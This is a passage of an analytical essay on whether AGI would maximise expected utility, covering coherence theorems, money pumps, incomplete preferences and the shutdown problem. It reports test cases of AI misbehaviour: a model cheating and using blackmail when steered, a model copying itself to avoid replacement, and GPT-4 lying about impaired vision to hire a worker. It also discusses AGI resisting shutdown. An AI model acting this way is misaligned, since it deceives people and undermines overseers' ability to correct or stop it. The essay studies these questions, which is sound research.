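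The argument from goals and reasoning therefore has to assume three more things: that the AGI's goal leaves out or undervalues something people care about, that the goal still gives it something to do when people want to stop it, and that resisting them looks worthwhile. Russell thought goals with the first flaw were already common. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks when this proved to be a bad objective. He took this as evidence that people can correct such mistakes, while Russell thought it showed that capable engineers make them. Both are right about Facebook, but the system its engineers corrected did not try to stop them.

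LeCun still expects people to stay in charge. In his conversation with Manyika, he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be smarter than the scientist they work for but let the scientist choose the topic. This is also a prediction about the systems' goals, since intelligence alone would not make an assistant accept direction.

### Whether the ideal reasoner is also a projection

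Other critics think people modelled the single-minded reasoner on themselves. In a 2017 essay, quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thought a machine willing to use up the world for one goal resembled a company pursuing profit. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees with him in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She observes that if she asked you for a cup of coffee, you would not start by trying to accumulate all the world's resources.

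The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) by imagining someone who points out how much fusion power plants would resemble stars and concludes that nobody will ever build such a plant. A resemblance between AI and companies is equally poor evidence that AI will not behave in this way. The picture could be accurate even if Chiang is right about why people find it convincing. But his criticism does mean that the picture's familiarity should not count in its favour.

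Mitchell's example is more of a challenge because it is about how intelligent beings actually behave. People who fetch coffee may also want to keep their friends and get back to work. If so, they may be reasoning very well about many goals, and the example counts only against giving an AGI a single goal without limits. Alternatively, people may consider a few options and take one that seems good enough. That would count against the idea of a maximiser itself, and experiments on choice could test whether people do this.

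The economists' rational agent, often called *homo economicus*, combines consistent choices with self-interest. Only the consistency comes from expected utility theory. Self-interest is a human motive, and people who use the theory to forecast AI behaviour can assume it without noticing. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that genuinely selfish creatures could still sustain a global economy, with somewhat more spending on policing. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) modelled a superintelligence as an acquisitive ruler. In his model, competition would restrain it if people could flee to a rival superintelligence. If they could not, its stake in what they produced would give it a reason not to ruin them.

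These forecasts are more hopeful than Omohundro's or Yudkowsky's, though they also assume a rational agent. They depend on the AGI wanting something that people can supply, and a machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might have more use for electricity than for people. Yampolskiy and Fox reject Hanson's similar 2009 argument for this reason, saying that a machine far more powerful than any state would not fear punishment and might not need to trade.

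Timaite and Castelle (2025) offer a different criticism, from sociology, in *Agents without Agency*. They argue that AI researchers wrongly treat agency as something an individual system possesses, when it is a status that people give one another in particular social settings. They also warn that calling a model an agent can help its developer avoid blame, which is a good reason to keep track of who built and deployed it. But whether people call a chess program an agent doesn't change how well it plays.

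### Systems that learn from human text

Yampolskiy and Fox made an exception for minds modelled on the human mind, and Bostrom thought that a detailed computer copy of a human brain might inherit its motives. Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, fall between a brain copy and a program built from scratch. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing, and developers then train it to behave as an assistant. Representing a character as frightened helps the model predict what that character will say next. A model could therefore learn patterns that work somewhat like human motives, although it never had ancestors that needed them.

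Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found such patterns in *Persona Vectors* for traits such as malice and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They instructed a model to show a trait, then to avoid it, and compared its internal activity in the two cases. The average difference gave them a direction, and when they pushed the model's activity along it, the model showed more of the trait. Further training could also shift a model's character, even when the training examples contained ordinary mistakes and no malice.

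Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did similar work on emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They found patterns inside one of the company's Claude models that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm and that affect its behaviour. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat on a programming task or use blackmail in a test scenario. The researchers called these patterns functional emotions and stressed that they do not show that the model feels anything.

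This makes motives and reasoning harder to separate than the chess program suggests. If strengthening one pattern makes a model cheat more on the same task, its task and skill are not enough to predict what it will do. It may be useful to ask how a desperate person would behave, and this is no longer anthropomorphism because there is evidence for the comparison in this case.

The same training also makes it easy to see motives that are not there. Quanta Magazine examines a popular story in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and told him it had impaired vision. Researchers had instructed it to hire someone through that website and had given it a false name and a credit card. GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself, but people with poor sight do complain about these puzzles online, so its training text had made the excuse an obvious one.

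Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine compares his account with transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research. The testers had told the model to promote renewable energy at all costs, then shown it a company email saying that a model without this goal would replace it. When the magazine asked Hinton about a survival instinct, he gave an explanation that doesn't assume one, saying that a sufficiently intelligent agent will see that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it.

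The transcripts are poor evidence of a will to live, but they do not rule out Hinton's explanation. The model may have worked out that copying itself would serve the goal it had been given, or it may have continued a kind of story common in its training text. Testers could try to separate these explanations by making the replacement just as committed to renewable energy. A model reasoning from the goal would then have little reason to copy itself, while one with a survival instinct still would. If the model copied itself anyway, testers would need to remove the science fiction cues from the scene to see whether it was only following the story.

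*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) argues that research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers do not want, needs more experimental controls. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits. In one famous anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She might have been inventing a name for the swan, or naming the water and then the bird. The same caution applies when people infer motives from what AI agents did in 2026.

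### Which human traits to expect

Training gives some reason to expect a language model to show human traits that are common in text and that later training rewards or leaves alone, such as politeness, flattery, familiar excuses, and the ways people bargain or make threats. Kindness is also common in human writing, and developers try to reinforce it. But a model that writes kindly may not act kindly when kindness conflicts with its task, so testers have to check that separately. Predictions based on human text should also become less reliable as a system learns more of its behaviour by trial and reward, because a strategy that no person would have thought of can still succeed.

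There is much less reason to expect an AGI to have traits that depend on having a body or on having evolved. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an AI would need something like a living body, which falls apart unless it maintains itself, to care about its own survival. Today's language models have nothing like this, since their words do not affect whether they continue to exist in the way that eating does for an animal. Even if Di Paolo is right, a system could still protect itself in order to complete a task, just as a chess program can protect its queen without caring about it.

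The same goes for hunger, sexual jealousy and tiredness. A model may write about them convincingly because people have written about them so often. But if a chatbot says it is worn out after a long conversation, its user has no reason to think that rest would improve its answers.

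## Whether theorems show that a competent agent must maximise expected utility

Writers on AI safety have often said that mathematicians have proved Bales's first premise, that violating the axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. In the usual version, given in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit any consistent ordering of outcomes must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The circular taxi ride is a clear case, because staying in Berkeley would have left the passenger in the same place with $150 more. But that example involves only one kind of inconsistency, and the axioms rule out several.

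### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known result is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent between them. The four axioms are:

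| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Its preferences form a consistent order |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 | It will risk C for a high enough chance of A, but will keep B if the risk of C is too great |
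| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1 | Mixing the same chance of C into both options does not change which it prefers |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) × u(o)

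where the sums run over every outcome o, and L(o) is the probability that L gives to o. Apart from its scale and zero point, u is unique.

The umbrella example shows how an agent's preferences determine its utilities. We can set the utility of the best outcome (dry without an umbrella) at 1 and the worst (wet) at 0. The utility of staying dry with an umbrella is then the probability of the best outcome in the gamble between those two that the agent finds exactly as good. The agent was undecided when the chance of rain was 20%, so that gamble has an 80% chance of the best outcome, and the utility is 0.8, or 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

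Completeness and transitivity let the agent rank the outcomes. Continuity guarantees that each outcome has a balancing gamble, which is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good as that outcome. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its balancing gamble. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and that chance is its expected utility.

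If an agent violates an axiom, no utility function fits its preferences, but this proof doesn't show that the agent will be any worse off. Many people violate independence in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and the theorem alone gives them no reason to regret it.

### What the other theorems add

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is also a representation theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, while Savage derived both credences and utilities from the agent's preferences. Losses don't appear in his theorem either.

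Dutch book arguments show that someone whose credences break the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 60% that it will rain tomorrow and 60% that it won't. She will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. These arguments give her a reason to have credences that obey the laws of probability, but they don't restrict what she prefers.

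The complete class theorem comes closest to what Arbital describes. A policy specifies what an agent will do after each possible observation, as when a doctor decides in advance which treatment to give for each test result. By this theorem, a policy is not dominated by any other if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of non-zero probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't be used to show that they must be.

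The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through this list in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and concluded that none of the theorems shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Several commenters objected to the title because von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem about some kind of coherence. Thornley replied that people could use the name "coherence theorem" for whatever they liked, but the claim about dominated strategies would still have no proof. We need a further argument to connect the axioms with losses, usually the money pump.

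### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent then holds what it began with, less three pence, and repeating this a thousand times would cost it £30.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the agent cares about. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent has wasted its money if it cares only about the flavour it ends up with, but not if it enjoys making the swaps. Someone who uses a money pump to predict behaviour therefore has to say in advance what the agent's preferences are about, because otherwise any behaviour will fit some utility function.

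The pump also works only if the agent considers each trade on its own. An agent could foresee all three trades and refuse the first, or never trade with strangers. But it would then be turning down something it prefers at a price it is willing to pay, so an agent with circular preferences can't both follow them at every step and keep its money.

A similar money pump works against an agent that violates independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a ticket that gives B on heads and C on tails to one that gives A on heads and C on tails. It holds the ticket for A or C and pays a penny to exchange it for the ticket for B or C. If the coin lands heads, it gets B and pays another penny to swap B for A. It ends up with A less two pence on heads, or C less a penny on tails. Either way, it would have done better to keep its original ticket. Again, the agent could avoid the loss by remembering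 why it exchanged the tickets and sticking to its plan. This kind of memory matters even more for completeness.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness can seem too obvious to need an argument. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the common defence that people do, in the end, make choices. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applies the same idea to machines, claiming that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to choose actions.

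But an agent can choose between two things without having ranked them. Thornley imagines someone choosing between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. She doesn't mind which she gets, and if we add a dollar to one pot, she will prefer it. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls the first case indifference and the second a preferential gap.

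No utility function can represent this gap. She has no preference between the album and the egg, or between the album and the egg with a dollar, so a utility function would have to give all three the same utility. But it would also have to give the egg with a dollar a higher utility than the egg alone, because she prefers to have the dollar.

Doubts about completeness date from the beginnings of modern decision theory. *Constructive Decision Theory* notes that Savage had difficulty separating indifference from incompleteness, and that Robert Aumann and others denied that rationality requires complete preferences. It adds that preferences can be incomplete because comparing options can take too much time or computation. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) explains that mathematicians can represent incomplete preferences with a set of expected utilities instead of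 just one. The agent prefers one option to another if it is ranked higher by every expected utility in the set, and the options are incomparable if the rankings conflict.

The money pump for completeness is a sequence of two trades. Let A+ be the egg with a dollar, A the egg alone, and B the album. An agent that has A+ is offered B in exchange. It has no preference between them, so it might accept. It is then offered A in exchange for B, and it might accept that too. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with A instead of A+ and has lost a dollar.

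Thornley objects that the agent's preferences never push it into these trades. It can avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, it will refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. This policy doesn't complete its preferences, because in a fresh choice between the egg and the album it could still take either, and an extra dollar still wouldn't decide the choice.

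He also proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences. If it did, the agent would have given up some option X and then faced a choice between Y and Z, where it prefers Y to Z but the policy makes it take Z because Y is worse than X. Since Z is worse than Y, it is also worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would never have given up X to choose between two worse options. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

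A commenter pointed out that the policy goes wrong when an agent turns down £10 for a good gamble, loses, and is then offered £9. The agent should take the £9, but the policy forbids this because £9 is worse than the £10 it turned down. Thornley agreed and limited the policy to cases in which the agent has not learned the result of any gamble in the meantime.

In his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson had already designed a stronger pump, in which an agent's preferences compel it to accept each losing step. His argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has given up. Thornley replies that even if this is a good principle of rationality, an AI system might not follow it. A system that remembers what it turned down can take that into account in later choices.

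If Thornley is right, the other axioms lose support too, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness. The three-pence pump still works against an agent whose strict preferences form a circle. But an agent can violate transitivity without such a circle for a trader to exploit, for example if it prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Thornley thinks Omohundro's original derivation confused avoiding circular preferences with satisfying transitivity.

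### Whether the gaps would last

One reply to Thornley is that his policy makes the agent's preferences complete in practice. An agent that has gaps in its preferences and sticks to its past choices may look the same from the outside as one that ranked everything from the beginning. Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AGI's behaviour, though he doesn't defend this at length. He sees Thornley as asking instead whether an AGI would actually decide by maximising expected utility.

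Thornley accepts that such an agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete after a sufficiently wide variety of choices, but adds that this might take a very long time or never happen. Until then, an observer could detect a gap in its preferences by giving it the same choice several times from a fresh start. If it sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, and does the same when the egg comes with a dollar, no single utility function predicts its choices well.

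An agent that remembers everything can protect itself from the pump, but its past choices may gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences. If it starts each task with no memory of the last, it will keep those gaps, but a trader could pump it by offering the album on Monday and the plain egg on Tuesday.

Sami Petersen turned Thornley's idea into a more general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent that follows this rule compares whole plans, discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and does not later switch to one that it would have discarded earlier. Petersen proved that an agent with gaps in its preferences that follows the rule will not accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

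Petersen also asked whether the rule would gradually force the agent to complete its preferences. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't mean that it preferred the hay, since it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen proved that when agents come across choices they had not imagined, there is a limit to how complete their preferences can become in practice, however many choices they face.

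A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule just moves the problem to the beginning, because an agent that commits to a plan at the first step has in effect completed its preferences then. This seems right once the agent has chosen its plan. But the gap in its preferences still matters to anyone trying to predict the plan beforehand, including people who want to know what an AGI will do before they build it.

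### Whether an agent would choose to close them

John Wentworth and David Lorell think that agents with gaps have a positive reason to get rid of them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), they imagine choosing pizzas together. They will swap the pizza they have for another only if both of them prefer the new one. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
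| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. As a pair, they therefore have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. They can therefore stay with mushroom even when they could have traded it for anchovy and then traded the anchovy for pepperoni, which both prefer.

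Before the offers arrive, they could agree that John will stop blocking the first swap and David will stop blocking the second. Suppose that over many dinners this agreement turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. John loses 10 on the first change and gains 20 on the second. David gains 20 and then loses 10. Each is 10 better off, and the number of anchovy pizzas hasn't changed. If one swap comes up more often, they can choose at random which vetoes to give up, so that the numbers still balance.

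After the deal, the pair prefers sausage most, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. This order matches the totals in the table, so one utility function now describes their choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, so incomplete preferences are an unstable basis for making AI safe.

They present the argument as a sketch and mention several weaknesses. For example, it assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that they ignore the future while trading but not while making the deal. Their starting rule is also poor, because an agent that swaps only for something it strictly prefers will refuse to go from A to B even when it knows that it could then go from B to A+. An agent that planned ahead, as Petersen's does, would see that the route through anchovy leads to pepperoni,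 and could avoid the loss without ranking anchovy permanently. So the pizza example shows that gaps in preferences harm an agent that considers each swap separately, but they may not harm a more capable one.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can cause other difficulties when the agent faces risk. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that if there are enough gaps, independence conflicts with the plausible principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. Suppose an agent values apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. It can have one apple and one orange, or toss a coin for three apples or three oranges. The coin toss is worth one and a half of each fruit on average, so an agent that averages in the usual way will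 prefer it. Yet the agent may prefer neither three apples nor three oranges to one of each. An agent that drops completeness may therefore have to give up one of these two principles as well.

Some researchers nonetheless want AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they are useful but still let people shut them down. If an agent were merely indifferent between being shut down now and later, a small bonus for staying on would make it resist. If it had a gap between those options instead, the bonus might make no difference, just as the extra dollar didn't affect the choice between the egg and the album. If this works, developers might deliberately build capable systems that violate completeness.

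### A penny for any risk

Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom, and that the nearest thing to one does not involve a sure loss.

Suppose an agent dreads some outcome C so much that it would pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, however small. This agent violates continuity. An agent that satisfies continuity would refuse to pay once the risk was small enough. For example, if C were as bad for it as losing £1 million, and it valued money in proportion to the amount, it would pay a penny only to avoid a risk greater than one in 100 million. The first agent's behaviour may seem excessive, but each penny buys it something it wants, a slightly smaller risk of C.

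Bales doubts that an AGI would have to avoid this. A system designed to reduce suffering might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so accept some fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could try to exploit this by asking for £100 and promising an infinite benefit. But the system would consider whether the swindler was lying and whether it could use the £100 better elsewhere.

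*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) describes a game in which a strategy is undominated but doesn't maximise expected utility. A whole number is hidden, and you can either name a number or refuse to play. If you name the hidden number, something terrible happens, and otherwise you win a small prize. No strategy dominates refusing, since any number you name could be the hidden one. But suppose you think losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to one, so some number must have a probability below one in two million of being the hidden one. Naming that number has a higher expected utility than refusing. The same reasoning works however bad losing is, unless it is infinitely bad.

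One commenter replied that someone who refuses every good bet because she might lose is surely making a mistake, even if no other strategy dominates hers. If so, avoiding dominated strategies is too weak a test to establish expected utility theory. The example also depends on infinitely many numbers, and the post leaves open whether the claim holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns.

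*A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) looks for a result in a much simpler setting, which leaves out chance and anything the agent might care about besides the final state.

Bales suggests two options for people who model AGI. They could drop continuity and give the agent a list of utility functions in order of priority, using the second only to break ties in the first, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Or they could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, which may be reasonable as long as they remember that they have assumed it. As with completeness, some researchers see violating continuity as desirable. One example is *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), where "non-Archimedean" describes utilities that violate continuity.

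### Whether an AGI would avoid exploitation

Even if every violation did expose an agent to a money pump, an AGI would satisfy the axioms only if it avoided all of these pumps. Bales's second premise is that it would avoid them all. He rejects this premise too, mainly because the drawbacks of complete protection would probably outweigh the benefits.

Many money pumps would never be used, because someone would have to know about an AGI's circular preferences, want to exploit them and be able to supply the goods. Most exploitation in real life uses other methods, such as lies from fraudsters or threats from employers and governments. An agent that satisfied all four axioms could still fall for a lie, so its developers might do better to spend their effort teaching it about fraud.

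Successful organisations also tolerate inconsistency. Suppose a company's board has three members and decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies vote this way despite strong competition. Bales takes this as a sign that the inconsistency does little harm or that voting has other benefits.

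An AGI with circular preferences might even have a reason not to correct them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it is designing a successor. It could remove the circle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original AGI would regard as paying to make things worse.

Computation is a more general obstacle. The formula for expected utility sums over every possible state of the world. If the agent describes the world with just 300 yes-or-no facts, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that only behaves as if it maximises expected utility doesn't have to carry out this sum. But some researchers argue that its choices would still have to match the answers in every case, so whatever produced them would have solved the same intractable problem.

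Bales thinks this objection is weaker than it seems. Expected utility theory may still describe an agent's behaviour fairly well if the agent uses a cruder description of the world, or a method that usually gives nearly the right answer. But approximation also uses resources, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that maximising expected utility is not always the best use of an agent's limited resources. For example, an agent that spends an hour finding the best route for a ten-minute walk loses more time than it saves.

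We can also define exploitation to account for limited computation. Levine describes a method called logical induction, in which a reasoner sets prices for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved, as if they were shares. It can't get every price right without already knowing all the proofs, so it only has to ensure that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits from its mistakes. A more powerful trader might still beat it.

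An AGI might likewise be safe from exploitation by people. Yudkowsky claimed only that people couldn't identify a large inconsistency in advance, and Bales considers a similar proposal, that an AGI would avoid the kinds of exploitation humans are capable of. This is much more plausible than complete consistency. It suggests that people shouldn't plan to control an AGI by tricking it into circular trades. But they couldn't use it to predict how the AGI would behave in situations that neither its training nor its opponents had tested.

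One commenter on Thornley's post argued that this weaker claim is enough for forecasting. An extremely powerful AI might violate the axioms only in one trivial case that never comes up. Strictly, no utility function would represent its preferences, but forecasters could ignore this. Thornley answered that his objection doesn't depend on exploits being rare. An agent with gaps in its preferences might face every possible trade and still avoid a sure loss, so its violations of the axioms could be large, common and permanent.

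### What the theorems establish

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an AGI's preferences satisfy all four axioms, it will choose as if it were maximising expected utility, and none of the objections affects this result. The money pumps add a good reason to expect that a capable agent won't keep paying for trades that return it to where it started, at least when those trades are expensive and easy to notice. But no theorem shows that a competent agent must satisfy completeness or continuity, and an agent can violate either one coherently. The arguments better support Bales's more modest conclusion that the risk of exploitation pushes AGI towards maximising expected utility, particularly in situations it often meets, though perhaps not strongly.

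An agent that violates the axioms isn't necessarily any safer. If its preferences come from a set of utility functions, it will still act decisively whenever they all agree. If they all count being switched off as a loss, the agent has as much reason to resist as one with a single utility function. An agent that violates continuity could be worse, since it might accept any finite loss to reduce a tiny risk of being switched off. Thornley's proposal for shutdown requires the agent to lack a preference between particular options, and lacking a preference between other options would not help.

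## What a utility function predicts about behaviour

Suppose an AGI satisfied all four axioms, so that its choices always matched some utility function. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that we could not predict anything about what the AGI would do from this alone, because every possible behaviour matches some utility function. If Shah is right, Bales's informativeness premise is doubtful even if the other two premises hold.

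Shah's proof is short. Call everything a system has observed and done so far its history, h. The system's policy gives its next action after each possible history. Now define a utility function by

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

and add up the utilities over a fixed number of steps. The system scores 1 at every step, and nothing could score more, so it maximises this function. The same construction works for a chess champion, for someone who keeps paying for circular taxi rides, and for a stone.

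### A robot that only twitches

A robot whose arm twitches once a second, whatever happens around it, perfectly maximises a utility function that gives one point per twitch. Over ten seconds it scores 10, and if it had stopped once to wave, it would have scored 9. No one can drain its money through a series of trades, because it doesn't trade.

The robot's twitching does not show that it wants to twitch, because a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would behave differently. Suppose a shelf will crush the robot after ten seconds unless it spends one second stepping aside, in which case it will last for 100 seconds. This robot would keep twitching until the shelf landed. One that wanted to maximise its twitches would step aside, because 99 twitches are better than 10. It might also stockpile batteries and resist anyone who tried to unplug it.

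The shelf example also shows why Shah's construction works only with a fixed number of steps. If the robot can last longer by stepping aside, a utility function that adds a point per step would favour stepping aside, which the robot doesn't do. We can fix this by giving a utility of 1 to any complete life in which the robot always follows its policy, and 0 to every other life. Twitching under the shelf then scores 1 and stepping aside scores 0.

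This repaired function fits everything the robot will ever do, but nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot would do in every situation, so nobody can use it to predict the robot's behaviour. The utilities in the umbrella example, by contrast, let us predict the agent's choice at a chance of rain it had never faced.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarises Shah's argument in three steps. Coherence arguments don't exclude any behaviour, some behaviour isn't directed at a goal, and so coherence arguments don't imply that an agent has goals. Shah still thought people were likely to build systems with goals, and he did not conclude that AGI would be safe. He argued that anyone who predicts danger needs a reason other than coherence arguments to expect those goals. Katja Grace, the page's main author, thinks coherence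 arguments still create some pressure towards having goals.

If an AGI could foresee exactly where each action would lead, the axioms about lotteries would not constrain its choices, and the other axioms would require only that it rank outcomes consistently. An AGI could meet that requirement while ranking "people stay in charge" above everything else.

### Restricting utility to outcomes

One reply is that nobody meant a utility function like Shah's. As with Thornley's ice cream swaps, the taxi rides are a waste only if the passenger cares about where he ends up and how much money he has, and not about the route. If utility can depend only on such outcomes, some behaviour no longer fits any utility function. *A simple toy coherence theorem* restricts utility in a similar way by giving value only to the final state, so a policy can be inconsistent. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to end up in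 Berkeley instead of San Francisco when she starts from Oakland, but pays $50 for the reverse when she starts from San Jose. If she cares only about her final city and her money, no utility function fits both choices.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe preferences at a single moment between hypothetical options, only one of which will happen. Judging a series of choices over time requires a new definition of coherence, and Ngo tried two.

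If an outcome is the whole course of the universe, no series of choices is incoherent, for the reason Shah gives. The passenger may prefer universes in which he goes round in a circle. If an outcome is a snapshot of the universe at one instant, an agent is coherent when we can give each snapshot a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value from then on. This definition is close to how researchers usually set up reinforcement learning, and under it the passenger is incoherent if he could have stayed where he was.

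But no theorem requires an agent to care about snapshots, and many reasonable goals are not about them. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who keep promises or refuse to lie also care about how outcomes come about, and an AI service that must finish its work within a limit on time and resources might too.

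No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function either, so the passenger's preferences might have changed between taxis. Ngo grants that such a change would rarely explain the behaviour of a highly capable AGI, because the AGI would usually resist changes to its goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

Another difficulty is that no snapshot recurs exactly. When the passenger gets back to Berkeley he is older and has new memories, so strictly he is in a new state and his three payments don't conflict. We can't solve this by leaving memories out, because some sensible round trips would then look like mistakes. A scout who leaves a safe camp for dangerous ground and then returns is back where she started, but she has learned something.

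In everyday life we ignore many small differences between situations. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call him inconsistent, even though the situations differ because he now remembers refusing. The axioms don't specify which differences an agent should ignore. An agent could treat the pattern of static on a television, or the exact moment at which some leaves rustle, as immensely important.

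To predict behaviour from a utility function, we have to group situations by the features we think the agent cares about. Ngo thought that the standard arguments no longer apply once we do this, and that we should replace formal coherence with an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the post's overall argument. His two main objections don't depend on the definitions, only on the examples of the book and the returning passenger.

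He may be too pessimistic about grouping situations. If developers reward a delivery robot for the parcels it delivers and never for how leaves move, a forecaster can reasonably bet that the robot will treat two afternoons with the same deliveries as equally good. The forecaster could then use expected utility theory to work out which route the robot will take. But the bet depends on evidence about how the developers trained the robot, and the theorem is useful only with that evidence.

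### Simple functions and new situations

Another reply is to allow every utility function but treat simple ones as more likely. "Deliver as many parcels as possible" is a short description, while a list of the right action after every possible history would be too long for any real machine to store. Orseau and colleagues compared agents and devices in a similar way. This approach also gives a sensible result for the twitching robot. The shortest description of the robot is the rule "twitch every second", and adding a utility function would make that description longer without improving any forecast.

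Simplicity is not enough, though. "Maximise the number of twitches" is also short and fits the robot's first nine seconds perfectly, but it leads to the wrong prediction about the shelf. The simplest description also depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knows nothing about electronics might predict a laptop best by supposing that it wants to install updates and hates getting hot, but it doesn't follow that the laptop would try to stop someone from replacing it.

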